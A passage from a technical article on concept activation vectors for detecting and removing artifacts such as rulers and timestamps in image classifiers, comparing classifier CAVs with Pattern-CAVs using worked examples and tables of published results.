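| Biased | 1 | 3 | (4, 3) | 1 |

The first neuron alone can't separate the two sets, because a value of 2 or 3 may come from a clean image or a biased one. Subtracting the second neuron's value from the first's removes the lighting and leaves *t*. The best separating direction is therefore (1, −1), and a linear SVM fitted to these six images finds it. This direction is 45 degrees away from (1, 0). Its two weights are equal in magnitude, although the second neuron doesn't respond to the artifact at all and is useful to the SVM only as a measure of the lighting.

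*Learning how to explain neural networks* (2017) used an example of this kind to criticise several methods for explaining predictions. It calls the informative part of the data the signal and the unrelated part the distractor. If the distractor changes direction while the signal stays the same, the weights change direction too. *Pattern-Guided Integrated Gradients* (2020) explains that the weights must stay perpendicular to the distractor to cancel it, so the distractor determines their direction and a change in the signal affects only their size. If the lighting in the example added (1, 2) instead of (1, 1), and the artifact's own effect stayed the same, the best direction would be (2, −1), 27 degrees from the artifact's direction. If the lighting added (2, 1), the best direction would be (1, −2), 63 degrees away.

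For a CAV, the distractor includes everything in the images unrelated to the artifact, such as skin tone, hair, lesion shape and random noise.

### The Pattern-CAV

Pahde and colleagues predict the activation *a<sub>i</sub>* from the label *t<sub>i</sub>*, the reverse of what a classifier does. Their model is *a<sub>i</sub>* ≈ *t<sub>i</sub>h* + *c*, where *c* is the activation expected when the label is 0 and *h* is the change that comes with the artifact. They choose *h* and *c* to minimize the sum of squared errors.

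This amounts to fitting a separate straight line for each neuron *j*. For any slope *h<sub>j</sub>*, the best constant is the neuron's mean activation minus *h<sub>j</sub>* times the mean label. Putting that into the sum of squared errors leaves

$$\sum_i \bigl((a_{ij} - \bar a_j) - h_j (t_i - \bar t)\bigr)^2$$

where a bar marks a mean over all the images. Setting the derivative with respect to *h<sub>j</sub>* to zero gives

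$$h_j = \frac{\sum_i (a_{ij} - \bar a_j)(t_i - \bar t)}{\sum_i (t_i - \bar t)^2} = \frac{\operatorname{cov}(a_j, t)}{\operatorname{var}(t)}$$

The Pattern-CAV is the vector of these slopes. When biased images are labeled 1 and clean images 0, it equals the average biased activation minus the average clean activation. Each slope is the covariance between a neuron's activation and the label, divided by the variance of the labels. If a share *p* of the images is biased, the variance is *p*(1 − *p*), and the covariance is *p*(1 − *p*) times the difference between the neuron's mean activation in the biased images and its mean in the clean ones, so the factor *p*(1 − *p*) cancels.

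In the table above, the average biased activation is (3, 2) and the average clean one is (2, 2). Their difference is (1, 0), the artifact's true direction. The lighting drops out because it is the same on average in both sets. In general, the covariance between the activation and the label is

$$\operatorname{cov}(a, t) = \operatorname{var}(t)\,(1, 0) + \operatorname{cov}(e, t)\,(1, 1)$$

and the last term is zero if *e* is unrelated to the artifact. If the biased images were also brighter on average, it would not be zero, and the Pattern-CAV would lean towards the lighting. This is another reason to choose comparable clean images.

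The idea comes from brain imaging, where researchers fit linear models that decode a person's choices or perceptions from measured signals. *Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain* describes how such a model can give weight to a place in the brain that carries no relevant signal, simply to cancel noise. The remedy, called the Haufe transformation, converts the weights into a pattern by multiplying them by the covariance matrix of the measurements and dividing by the variance of the target. It also works on the six images:

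$$\frac{1}{1/4}\begin{pmatrix} 11/12 & 2/3 \\ 2/3 & 2/3 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ -1 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

The misleading weights therefore contain the right direction, but it takes the covariance of the activations to recover it.

### How far the two vectors diverge

In *Navigating Neural Space*, Pahde and colleagues first compared the two kinds of CAV on simulated activations with two neurons. The artifact added (1, 0), and each neuron had independent noise with variance σ². They then added noise that both neurons shared, along the direction (sin τ, cos τ), and rotated it by changing the angle τ. The Pattern-CAV kept pointing along (1, 0), while the classifier CAV turned. Their proof shows that the direction with the least noise for a given gap between the two sets is

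$$\left(1,\; -\frac{\sin\tau \cos\tau}{\sigma^2 + \cos^2\tau}\right)$$

Logistic regression has a better expected fit along this direction than along (1, 0), and with enough images an SVM has a wider expected margin. At τ = 45° with almost no independent noise, the formula gives (1, −1), as in the example above. With σ² = 0.5 it gives (1, −0.5), which is only 27 degrees from (1, 0). The weights tilt less because subtraction can't cancel noise that neurons don't share.

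A difference in scale between neurons causes a separate error. Multiplying one neuron's activations by 10 makes the artifact's effect on that neuron 10 times larger, and the Pattern-CAV changes accordingly. Logistic regression without a penalty on large weights instead divides the neuron's weight by 10, because a smaller weight now produces the same score. If the artifact's direction and the weights were both (1, 1) before the change, the direction becomes (10, 1) and the weights become (0.1, 1), which are almost 79 degrees apart. Rescaling the activations before fitting reduces this error, but developers often omit that step.

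To test real networks, the researchers needed to know the true direction. They used three collections in which they could add or remove a feature at will:

- **Skin photographs.** They put a timestamp on 1% of the melanomas in ISIC2019.
- **Hand X-rays.** They increased the brightness of 20% of the images in one of five age groups. The collection has 12,611 X-rays of children, and the task was to estimate the age of the bones.
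- **FunnyBirds.** In this set of computer-generated birds, a single part, such as a yellow beak of a certain shape, defined each of ten classes. The other parts were random.

For each image, they made a version with the feature and a version without it, and subtracted one activation from the other to get the change in activation that the feature causes. They then measured the cosine similarity between each CAV and these changes, averaged over the images. In all 13 convolutional layers of VGG16 and on all three collections, the Pattern-CAV was significantly closer to the true changes than the SVM's CAV. It was also closer when they rescaled the activations first. However, the SVM's CAV was better at separating images with the feature from images without it.

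This comparison favours the Pattern-CAV to some extent by design. If the biased and clean sets contained the same images with and without the feature, the average of the individual steps would be exactly the difference between the two sets' averages. The step is still a reasonable standard, because it is what a developer wants to know in order to undo the artifact's effect. Individual neurons also support the result. In the vectors for the timestamp, the neurons with the largest values in the Pattern-CAV responded to the timestamp, while those in the classifier CAV also included some that responded to unrelated things.

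A better direction should also lead to a better correction. The researchers trained the networks further with a penalty for sensitivity to changes along the CAV, then tested them on images that all contained the artifact. The table shows the accuracies for the two planted artifacts.

| Network | Artifact | No correction | SVM's CAV | Logistic regression's CAV | Pattern-CAV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
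| VGG16 | Timestamp | 0.28 | 0.36 | 0.37 | 0.69 |
| ResNet50 | Timestamp | 0.51 | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | Timestamp | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.72 |
| ViT | Timestamp | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| VGG16 | Brightness | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.75 |
| ResNet50 | Brightness | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.59 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | Brightness | 0.46 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| ViT | Brightness | 0.38 | 0.48 | 0.62 | 0.61 |

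The Pattern-CAV was the best or nearly the best choice in every row, but its advantage varied widely. For VGG16 with timestamps, it raised the accuracy from 0.28 to 0.69, while the classifier CAVs hardly helped. In most other rows, logistic regression came within five points of it. The SVM's CAV was less reliable. For the vision transformer with timestamps, the SVM's CAV gave lower accuracy than no correction, and for VGG16 with extra brightness, it reduced the accuracy on clean images from 0.78 to 0.69, while the Pattern-CAV left it at 0.78.

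With real band-aids, the choice of CAV made almost no difference to accuracy. VGG16 reached 0.78 with the SVM's CAV and 0.79 with the Pattern-CAV, and each of the other three networks had the same accuracy with both. The uncorrected networks already scored between 0.75 and 0.83 on these images, so there was little accuracy to recover. But the share of VGG16's relevance that fell on the band-aid dropped from 51% before correction to 46% with the SVM's CAV and to 31% with the Pattern-CAV.

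### Which vector for which job?

A developer can compute both vectors from the same images. Classifier CAVs are better for predicting whether an image contains the artifact, while Pattern-CAVs are better for changing the network. Pahde and colleagues follow this division in their work on medical images, using SVMs to search for further biased images and recommending Pattern-CAVs for correction.

The six images show why. To decide whether an activation of (3, 2) comes from a biased image, we can project it onto (1, −1). This gives 1, the value for every biased image in the table. Projecting it onto (1, 0) instead gives 3, which could also come from a clean image with brighter lighting.

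Removing the artifact from (3, 2) should give (2, 2), the activation of the same image without the artifact. Subtracting (1, 0) does this. Moving along (1, −1) until the score equals that of a clean image instead gives (2.5, 2.5). The linear classifier would classify this as clean, but the lighting has changed from 2 to 2.5. If the later layers use the lighting, or anything else that the weights cancel, the correction distorts valid information. The same error affects tests of whether a network relies on an artifact, including the TCAV score, because they also measure what happens when the activation moves along the vector.

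### How many images does it take?

There is no general minimum number of images. Kim and colleagues used a search engine to collect 30 pictures for each of several concepts. These were enough to show that arms mattered more than the other concepts for recognising dumbbells, presumably because many of the network's training pictures of dumbbells showed someone lifting one. But Kim and colleagues say only that so few pictures were sufficient "in some cases", and arms are a fairly distinct concept.

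A Pattern-CAV is a difference between two averages, so its random error shrinks with the square root of the number of images. Clean images are usually plentiful, so the number of confirmed biased images limits its accuracy. When Pahde and colleagues gradually reduced that number for the timestamp in VGG16, the Pattern-CAV stayed closer to the true direction than the classifier CAVs did. In their simulations with overlapping sets, an SVM's direction also changed noticeably from one random sample to the next. Unlike the Pattern-CAV, the classifier CAVs also depend on λ, which is difficult to tune with few images.

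Mistakes in the labels also matter less for the Pattern-CAV. When the researchers labelled a growing share of clean images as biased, the classifier CAVs quickly became worse, while the Pattern-CAV stayed accurate because the mistakes shorten the average step without changing its direction. In the example, if 20% of the supposedly biased images are really clean, the step shrinks from (1, 0) to (0.8, 0). This holds only if the mislabelled images are otherwise typical. If they all share some other feature, such as dark hair, that feature will enter the vector.

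These results are encouraging for a developer who starts with a small cluster, but they come from a planted timestamp that looks much the same in every image. Real artifacts vary more, and the confirmed images may not show all of that variation.

Pahde and colleagues tried to find the direction without labels using CRAFT, a method that breaks the activations of many images down into a set of recurring directions. The best of these was closer to the timestamp's true direction than the SVM's CAV was, but not as close as the Pattern-CAV. They could identify the best one because they knew the true direction. Without that knowledge, a person has to inspect the directions to find one that represents the artifact, and there may not be one.

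### When a single direction is not enough

Both kinds of CAV assume that the artifact shifts the activation in roughly the same direction in every image. Suppose the artifact is faulty exposure, which moves the activation to −1 in images that are too dark and to +1 in images that are too bright, while clean images stay at 0. No single boundary separates the biased images from the clean ones, and if there are as many dark images as bright ones, the difference between the biased and clean averages is zero.

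*Concept Activation Regions* (2022) proposes a non-linear alternative that represents a concept as a region of activation space. It uses a kernel, a function that measures how similar two activations are. A radial kernel depends only on the distance between them. An activation belongs to the concept's region if it is more similar to the examples with the concept than to those without it. Comparing each activation with every example would be slow for large sets, so the method fits a support vector classifier with the same kernel to find the boundary. This boundary can be curved, and the region can consist of separate parts, so the region could include both the dark and the bright images.

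A developer can use a region to tell whether an image contains the artifact, but it doesn't provide the single direction that correction methods in the ClArC family need to subtract from the activation or penalise during training. For faulty exposure, a developer could compute one CAV for the dark images and another for the bright ones.

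## Does the vector capture the artifact and nothing else?

A linear classifier trained to recognise rulers, called a probe, can also learn a shortcut. If the photographs with rulers tend to show paler skin, the probe can use the skin as a clue, and its weights will then represent pale skin as well as rulers. Researchers often judge a CAV by how accurately the probe sorts held-out images. Like the ordinary test of an image classifier, this test can miss the shortcut, because the held-out photographs with rulers also tend to show paler skin.

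One might expect a probe to ignore the skin when the rulers alone are enough to separate the two sets perfectly. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) proved in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that it may not. They studied networks that process text, but the proof is about activations in general. An SVM that can separate two sets looks for the widest gap between them, and an accompanying feature can widen the gap without improving the accuracy. Suppose one neuron responds to rulers and another to pale skin:

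| Image | Ruler neuron | Skin neuron |
|---|---|---|
| Biased, faint ruler | 1 | 1 |
| Biased, clear ruler | 3 | −1 |
| Clean | −1 | −1 |
| Clean | −3 | 1 |

The ruler neuron separates the sets without error, and pale skin is equally common in both. If the probe uses only the ruler neuron, the nearest images lie at a distance of 1 from the boundary. Along the direction (1, 1), all four images lie at a distance of about 1.41, so the SVM gives the skin as much weight as the ruler.

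The Pattern-CAV is correct for these four images. The averages are (2, 0) and (−2, 0), so their difference points along the ruler neuron. But this works only because the skin tones cancel, and they would not cancel if pale skin were more common in the biased images.

### Recognising horses without having seen one

Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) measured how serious the problem is in *Probing the Probes*. They took a ResNet50 trained on ImageNet and 148 kinds of object, such as cars, dogs and buildings, from a collection in which people had outlined the objects. For each kind, they did the following:

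1. Fit a probe to separate 50 images with the object from 50 without it.
2. Run the probe on more images without the object until it has wrongly accepted 50 of them.
3. Fit a second probe, using these 50 false positives in place of the images with the object.
4. Test both probes on 100 new images with the object and 100 without it.

The second probe for "horse" was therefore trained on images with no visible horse. On average, the second probes were right 74% of the time, compared with 81% for the ordinary ones and 50% for guessing. The two vectors for the same object had a mean cosine similarity of 0.62. For comparison, the vectors for "sink" and "toilet", objects that often appear in the same rooms, had a similarity of 0.44.

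The similarity is partly a result of the procedure, which picks the false positives because they score highly along the first vector. Some of the shared features are also reasonable. The false positives for "dog" suggested that the probe detected features of living animals, which dogs do have, whereas those for "building" suggested that it detected the sky. So the similarity of 0.62 doesn't measure how much of a vector is wrong. The accuracies give a stronger reason for doubt. If a vector can reach 74% accuracy without a single example of the object, then 81% accuracy is poor evidence that a vector represents the object.

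Photographs of one type of skin lesion vary less than street scenes and kitchens do, so a vector for "ruler" probably captures fewer features that accompany rulers. Those it captures may be harder for a person to notice.

### Better measures than accuracy

Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues propose three other measures:

- **Hard accuracy** is the probe's accuracy after the researchers have replaced the background of each test image with a random one. A probe that recognises horses by the grass should now fail.
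- **The segmentation score** is the share of the evidence for the object that comes from inside its outline. At each position in the layer's grid, one multiplies the activations by the probe's weights and adds up the results over all neurons. Only positions with a positive total count as evidence.
- **Augmentation robustness** shows whether the vector responds to changes that should make no difference, such as flipping the image, removing its colour, adding noise or replacing the background. If such a change moves the activation of image *i* by Δ<sub>i</sub>, and the vector *v* has length 1, the robustness over *N* images is

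$$R = 1 - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{|v^\top \Delta_i|}{\lVert \Delta_i \rVert}$$

They compared several kinds of probe. A segmentation probe learns weights whose evidence map matches the object's outline as closely as possible. A mixed vector is the average of a classifier CAV and a segmentation vector. Each kind also has a translation-invariant version, which uses the same weight for a neuron at every position in the image. The table shows averages over five runs with 50 images in each set.

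| Vector | Accuracy | Hard accuracy | Segmentation score | Robustness to a new background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier CAV | 0.83 | 0.55 | 0.16 | 0.94 |
| Pattern-CAV | 0.80 | 0.54 | 0.14 | 0.91 |
| Segmentation | 0.63 | 0.59 | 0.23 | 0.99 |
| Mixed | 0.83 | 0.57 | 0.19 | 0.96 |
| Classifier CAV, translation-invariant | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.19 | 0.96 |
| Pattern-CAV, translation-invariant | 0.82 | 0.54 | 0.16 | 0.91 |
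| Segmentation, translation-invariant | 0.73 | 0.61 | 0.23 | 0.99 |
| Mixed, translation-invariant | 0.85 | 0.59 | 0.21 | 0.97 |

With new backgrounds, the classifier CAV's accuracy drops from 83% to 55%, which is close to guessing. The translation-invariant segmentation probe does best, at only 61%. Part of the drop may come from the pasted images looking unnatural to the network. The robustness scores are all high because two unrelated directions in thousands of dimensions are nearly always close to perpendicular, so only the differences between the probes are informative. Using outlines and ignoring position both helped. The mixed translation-invariant vector was a good compromise because it had the highest ordinary accuracy, and only the two segmentation probes had higher hard accuracy.

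The Pattern-CAV had the lowest hard accuracy, and more training images did not improve its accuracy. It relies on an average, so if 99 of 100 horse pictures show a pasture, the one picture on a beach hardly changes it. A classifier trained on the same pictures will adjust its weights if it gets the beach picture wrong. This limits the case for Pattern-CAVs, because the strongest evidence for them came from timestamps and brightness changes that researchers added to images regardless of what else was in them. Real rulers may tend to appear with particular other features, and then the choice of clean images matters more than the choice between the two kinds of vector.

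Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues suggest that Pattern-CAVs could be particularly useful for removing biases because they include everything that accompanies the concept. That would be an advantage if all the accompanying features were irrelevant to the diagnosis, but if some are signs of disease, suppressing the vector suppresses those signs too.

Two of these measures also have limited use for artifacts. A band-aid has an outline, but extra brightness has no outline and no background to replace.

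### Entanglement

Two concepts are entangled when the vector for one also responds to the other. Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) studied this in *Explaining Explainability* with synthetic images of coloured, textured shapes. In the first version of the images, every combination of colour, shape and texture was equally likely. In the second, only triangles could be red, but they also came in other colours. In the third, all triangles were red and nothing else was. The researchers trained a network on each version and computed CAVs for all the colours, shapes and textures. The vectors for "red" and "triangle" were not positively similar in the first version and were slightly similar in the second. In the third, they were almost as similar as two vectors for the same concept.

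Even the small overlap produced a misleading result. One task was to recognise striped triangles, for which colour is irrelevant. In the second version, the TCAV score (the share of images whose class score rises after a small step along the CAV) was high for "red" as well as for "striped" and "triangle". But the network recognised all 2,374 test images with striped triangles, so it probably did not rely on redness. The vector for "red" had a high score because it also pointed towards "triangle".

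Vectors for concepts that never occur together can also point away from each other. An object can't be red and blue at once, and the vector for "red" partly encoded "not blue" and "not green". Likewise, the vector for an artifact that never occurs beside a certain type of lesion may partly encode "not that lesion".

Nicolson and colleagues then tested a melanoma classifier, using 70 example images for each concept. Probes for possible artifacts (rulers, dark corners and dark borders) were 80–90% accurate. Probes for medical signs, such as irregular streaks, were only 50–65% accurate when the comparison images were random skin photographs. Comparing each sign only with images that dermatologists had labelled as lacking it raised accuracy to 60–75%, but made the vectors harder to interpret. The vectors for "regular vascular structures" and "irregular vascular structures", which should be opposites,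 were more similar to each other than to those of any other concept. This is probably because both concepts had the same comparison images, so both vectors partly described how those images differed from the rest. The clean images used to build an artifact vector therefore need to be checked as carefully as the biased ones.

Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026) show in *ICON decomposition* that entanglement can make a developer see a shortcut that doesn't exist. They trained a VGG16 on skin photographs without the black circles, so it could not have learned to rely on them. Then they tested it on sets of photographs in which the circles were increasingly correlated with melanoma. The importance that a linear probe assigned to the circle rose with the correlation, to as much as 12% of the total for all the artifacts and classes. The scores based on CAVs stayed high throughout.

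In another test, the network did rely on circles but had never seen timestamps. The researchers added timestamps to some of the images with circles. Pattern-CAV assigned about 9% of the importance to timestamps, while classifier CAVs assigned between 0.5% and 11%, depending on the set of images.

Their alternative, ICON, measures how much of the variation in a layer's activations each label explains after accounting for the other labels and the class. It looks for the weighted mix of labels and the direction in activation space that vary together most strongly, removes what they explain, and repeats the search on what remains. It then divides the explained variation among the labels. If two labels could explain the same variation, ICON assigns it to the one with the larger weight. ICON assigned less than 1% to the circle and the timestamp in the last two layers. Across ten networks trained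 with circles in 0% to 90% of the melanomas, the circle's importance rose from about 0% to 43%.

The rule for shared variation avoids false alarms, but it could hide a real shortcut that nearly always accompanies a stronger feature. ICON also needs a label for every feature it analyzes. It reports how much variation none of the labels explains, so a developer can see that something may be missing.

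### Different layers, different vectors

A developer might compute a vector for "ruler" at two layers and expect them to mean the same thing. Nicolson and colleagues call two such vectors consistent if adding the first to the activation at the earlier layer has the same effect as adding the second at the later one. This must hold for every image:

$$f(a_1 + v_1) = f(a_1) + v_2$$

Here *f* is the part of the network between the two layers. They proved that this is possible only if *f* is a linear function plus a function that repeats exactly with every step of *v*<sub>1</sub>. Real networks are very unlikely to have this form. Suppose a neuron in the later layer outputs *x* − 1 when its input *x* is above 1, and 0 otherwise. Adding 1 to the input leaves the output unchanged if *x* was 0 but raises it by 1 if *x* was 2, so no single step at the later layer can match both changes.

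For "striped" in a ResNet50, even a vector optimised for consistency across layers did not match the vector from the earlier layer. Ordinary CAVs from different layers were still more consistent with each other than vectors from random images were, so they had something in common.

Layers usually agree on whether a concept raises or lowers a class score, but exceptions are not rare. Nicolson and colleagues rated the agreement from 0, where half the layers point each way, to 1, where they all agree. The average was 0.84 for the synthetic shapes and 0.87 for a selection of ImageNet classes. But 23% of the combinations of concept and class for the shapes, and 14% for ImageNet, scored 0.5 or less. In the melanoma classifier, the vector for "ruler" raised the melanoma score at one layer and lowered it at a later one. The two probes differed in accuracy by less than one percentage point, so accuracy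 was no basis for trusting one over the other.

*GCAV* (He, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) merges the vectors from all layers into one. The method compresses each layer's vector to a common size, trains the compressed vectors for the same concept to resemble one another, and combines them. It then translates the result back into a vector for each layer. The TCAV scores vary much less between layers afterwards, but the training explicitly penalises that variation, so the agreement is not evidence that the vectors are right. Reducing disagreement between layers can also hide a useful warning.

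### Position in the image

A vector with separate weights for each position can represent "ruler on the left" rather than just "ruler" if most of the example rulers are on the left. One can check for this by mapping the length of the vector's weights at each position. When Nicolson and colleagues used examples with red objects only on the left, the large weights were also on the left.

A vector can depend on where an artifact appears in the image, which is appropriate for some artifacts. In the melanoma classifier's earlier layers, the vector for "dark corners" had its largest weights in the corners. The vector for "dark borders" had them mainly at the top, although a border can be on any side. Randomly flipping the example images made the probes for all three artifacts more accurate but hardly changed the map of weights for dark borders, so the network itself may represent a border at the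 top differently from one at the bottom.

Keeping one value per neuron, as Pahde and colleagues do for the medical images, makes the vector translation-invariant. In the comparison by Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues, this improved the segmentation score of most vectors. It also made probes for "building" less likely to rely on the upper corners of the picture, as position-dependent probes often did, presumably because sky there indicates that the photograph was taken outdoors.

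### Finding better partners for the biased images

The most direct remedy is to choose better clean images. Delzer and Bender, like *Robust Semantic Interpretability* (2021), recommend matching the classes of the two sets, but this still leaves differences within a class, such as skin tone.

*Do vision models know that three is three?* (2026) describes a way to match images more closely without labelling every feature. It pairs each activation *a<sub>k</sub>* from one set with a different activation *b*<sub>π(*k*)</sub> from the other, and chooses the pairing π that makes the total distance as small as possible:

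$$\min_{\pi} \sum_{k} \lVert a_k - b_{\pi(k)} \rVert$$

Pairing biased images with clean ones would improve a Pattern-CAV only if there were more clean images to choose from. With sets of equal size, the average of the differences equals the difference between the averages, however the images are paired. With 50 biased images and 2,000 clean ones from the same class, a developer could keep only the 50 clean images that best match the biased ones. This method assumes that images with nearby activations are similar in everything except the concept. It will also favour clean images that happen to resemble the artifact, which shrinks the difference that the vector should represent.

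False positives can help too. If a probe for "ruler" accepts clean photographs because of pale skin, adding those photographs to the clean set makes pale skin a less useful clue. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues instead tried subtracting the false-positive vector's share from the original one:

$$v_{\text{new}} = v - (v_{\text{fp}}^\top v)\, v_{\text{fp}}$$

Both vectors have length 1, and the new one is perpendicular to *v*<sub>fp</sub>. To see what a vector captured, the researchers generated images that produced activations as close to its direction as possible. For "car", the original vector's image contained vegetation and pieces of road, which were much fainter after the subtraction. But the false-positive vector may also contain part of the real concept, such as the animal features for "dog", and the subtraction removes that part too.

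Such generated images exposed unwanted features better than the usual method of looking at the real images that most closely match the vector. The best-matching images for "car" contain cars whether the vector represents the car or the road. Only maps of where the evidence lies in an image revealed the reliance on the upper corners.

### Pulling entangled vectors apart

If the accompanying feature has labels too, a developer can compute both vectors and separate them. *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement* (Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2025) does this for 40 features of celebrity portraits. Beards and neckties occur almost only on men, so their vectors point in similar directions. When the researchers used the necktie vector with an image generator to add a tie to a portrait, the person also gained a moustache and glasses.

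Their method starts from Pattern-CAVs and adjusts them all together. It adds a penalty to the Pattern-CAV's usual loss:

$$L = L_{\text{CAV}} + \alpha \lVert CC^\top - I \rVert_F^2$$

The rows of *C* are the vectors, scaled to length 1, so *CC*<sup>⊤</sup> contains the cosine similarity of every pair. The penalty is the sum of the squared differences between the entries of *CC*<sup>⊤</sup> and those of the identity matrix *I*. A pair with a similarity of 0.5 appears twice in *CC*<sup>⊤</sup> and adds 2 × 0.5² = 0.5 to the penalty, while a perpendicular pair adds nothing. The weight α controls how strongly the method pushes the vectors toward being perpendicular, and a developer can give chosen pairs extra weight.

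The vectors became almost perfectly perpendicular, and on average they separated images with and without the feature nearly as well as before. Separation improved for some features, such as pale skin, and worsened for others, such as youth. It dropped sharply when α was very large. The adjusted necktie vector added a tie without the moustache. In a test with a planted timestamp that often appeared with a white box, the original timestamp vector also responded to the box, while the adjusted one responded mainly to the timestamp. Removing the adjusted vector from the network also reduced accuracy on clean images less than removing the original did.

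These results are useful, but perpendicular vectors can still be wrong. If one neuron responds to rulers and another to pale skin, the vectors (0.8, 0.6) and (−0.6, 0.8) are perpendicular, but each still mixes the two concepts. The true directions may also overlap, if the network uses some of the same neurons for a bluish tint and a blue-white veil. Making their vectors perpendicular would then make at least one of them wrong. Erogullari and colleagues measured correctness mainly by how well the vectors separate images. But classifier CAVs separate images better than Pattern-CAVs even though they point further from the true direction, so the timestamp test is stronger evidence than the separation scores. The method also can't separate a ruler from a feature that nobody has labelled.

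### Checks before using an artifact vector

1. **Compute it again.** *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025) points out that a CAV depends on the random choice of images and on randomness in the probe's training. Repeat the calculation with different subsets of images and compare the directions.
2. **Test the exceptions.** Measure accuracy separately on images where the artifact and its likely companions come apart, such as rulers on dark skin and pale skin without rulers.
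3. **Look at the mistakes.** Sort the clean images by their score along the vector and see what the highest-scoring ones have in common.
4. **Add the artifact yourself.** Paste it into clean images and compare the change in activation with the vector. A moderate mismatch doesn't prove that the vector is wrong, because the pasting itself can disturb the network.
5. **Compare it with other vectors.** Calculate its cosine similarity to the vectors for the class, for known medical signs and for other artifacts.
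6. **Try neighbouring layers.** If the apparent effect on the class score changes direction, don't rely on a single layer.
7. **Check the position.** Flip the test images, and if the vector has separate weights for each position, map them.

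## How does the vector find more biased images and locate the artifact in them?

An expert may get very few biased images from a cluster. One of Delzer and Bender's clusters contained only six. Developers need many more to compute an accurate vector, correct the network and test the result. Even a rough first CAV can help find them.

Pahde and colleagues give every image a bias score, which is the projection of its activation *a* onto the artifact's CAV *h*:

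$$s_{\text{bias}} = h^\top a$$

In an earlier example, adding a ruler to a photograph moved its activation from (2, 1, 0) to (4, 1, 1). With the CAV (2, 0, 1), the score rises from 4 to 9. (This score is a projection only if the CAV has length 1, but the length doesn't affect the order of the images.) A person can check the highest-scoring images first, though a high score doesn't prove that an image has a ruler, since other things can activate the same neurons.

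Kim and colleagues had already sorted images by their cosine similarity to a CAV, a measure that ignores the length of the activation. When they sorted pictures of stripes by a vector for "CEO", the top three showed pinstripes, perhaps because the CEOs in the example images wore suits and ties. They suggested that sorting could also reveal biases in the example images, so the sorted list can be used to check the vector as well as to find images.

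Pahde and colleagues also describe a version that uses relevance instead of activations, both to compute the vector and to score the images. Relevance depends on the class, so this version can distinguish between a feature's role as an artifact in one class and its valid role in another.

### The annotation loop

The search and the vector can improve each other:

1. Label the confirmed images "biased" and all the others "clean" for now.
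2. Compute a CAV from these labels.
3. Calculate the bias score of every image labelled "clean", and sort these images from highest to lowest.
4. Have a person check the top of the list and relabel the images that contain the artifact.
5. Return to step 2, and stop when a round changes no labels.

In this invented example, a developer has ten confirmed photographs of melanomas with rulers and 2,000 other melanoma photographs. In each round, a person checks the six unchecked photographs with the highest bias scores. The scores are in brackets.

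| Place | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ruler (9.1) | Ruler (8.8) | Dark hair (5.2) |
| 2 | Ruler (8.7) | Ruler (8.1) | Pale skin (5.0) |
| 3 | Parallel hairs (8.2) | Ink line (6.9) | Reflection (4.9) |
| 4 | Ruler (7.9) | Ruler (6.6) | Pale skin (4.9) |
| 5 | Pale skin (7.4) | Dark hair (5.8) | Ink line (4.7) |
| 6 | Ruler (7.3) | Pale skin (5.5) | Dark hair (4.6) |

The first round finds four photographs with rulers. They had counted as clean, which made the first vector less accurate, and they now count as biased. The second round finds three more and the third finds none, so the loop ends. The developer now has 17 photographs with rulers, and the person has checked 18 of the 2,000.

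The software should record which photographs the person has rejected and leave them out of later rounds. Otherwise the same photographs of hairs and pale skin could return each time, and once they filled the list, the loop would stop even if the next photograph in the ranking contained a ruler. The loop also never returns to the images labelled "biased", so it can't correct a mistake in the first set. Pahde and colleagues recommend checking images near the boundary between the two sets, where labelling errors are likely. These include the biased images with the lowest scores.

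They measured how well a CAV ranks images, which largely determines how many rounds the loop takes and how many images a person has to check. They did not measure either of those numbers.

### How good are the rankings?

Pahde and colleagues computed CAVs with SVMs for six artifacts and used them to rank test images that they had not used for fitting. For comparison, they ranked the same images by the activation of the best single neuron, which they had selected on a separate set of images.

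The main measure was average precision. For each biased image in the ranked list, one calculates the share of images up to and including it that are biased, then averages these shares. If a list has four biased images, in places 1, 2, 4 and 6, the shares are 1/1, 2/2, 3/4 and 4/6, and the average precision is 0.85. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random one scores about the share of biased images in the collection.

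A ranking can have a high AUC and still be of little practical use. Suppose a collection has 10 biased images and 990 clean ones, and the ranking puts 20 clean images first, then the 10 biased ones, then the rest. The AUC is 0.98, because each biased image ranks above 970 of the 990 clean ones. But someone who checks the top 20 images finds no biased ones, and the average precision is only 0.21.

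The table shows average precision, with the CAV first and the best single neuron second.

| Network and layer | Band-aid | Ruler | Black circle | Timestamp | Pacemaker | Brightness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16, layer 4 | 0.99 / 0.44 | 0.85 / 0.31 | 0.89 / 0.86 | 0.85 / 0.29 | 0.16 / 0.08 | 0.97 / 0.04 |
| VGG16, layer 7 | 1.00 / 0.31 | 0.92 / 0.40 | 0.86 / 0.83 | 0.63 / 0.63 | 0.62 / 0.25 | 0.98 / 0.04 |
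| VGG16, layer 10 | 1.00 / 0.29 | 0.93 / 0.68 | 0.86 / 0.88 | 0.74 / 0.52 | 0.87 / 0.52 | 1.00 / 0.12 |
| VGG16, layer 13 | 0.98 / 0.32 | 0.88 / 0.56 | 0.84 / 0.78 | 0.43 / 0.83 | 0.82 / 0.41 | 1.00 / 0.47 |
| ResNet50, block 1 | 1.00 / 0.85 | 0.87 / 0.24 | 0.92 / 0.17 | 0.87 / 0.82 | 0.26 / 0.13 | 1.00 / 0.73 |
| ResNet50, block 2 | 1.00 / 0.89 | 0.90 / 0.52 | 0.91 / 0.29 | 0.87 / 0.85 | 0.75 / 0.22 | 1.00 / 0.59 |
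| ResNet50, block 3 | 1.00 / 0.90 | 0.92 / 0.70 | 0.86 / 0.26 | 0.96 / 0.83 | 0.83 / 0.20 | 1.00 / 0.92 |
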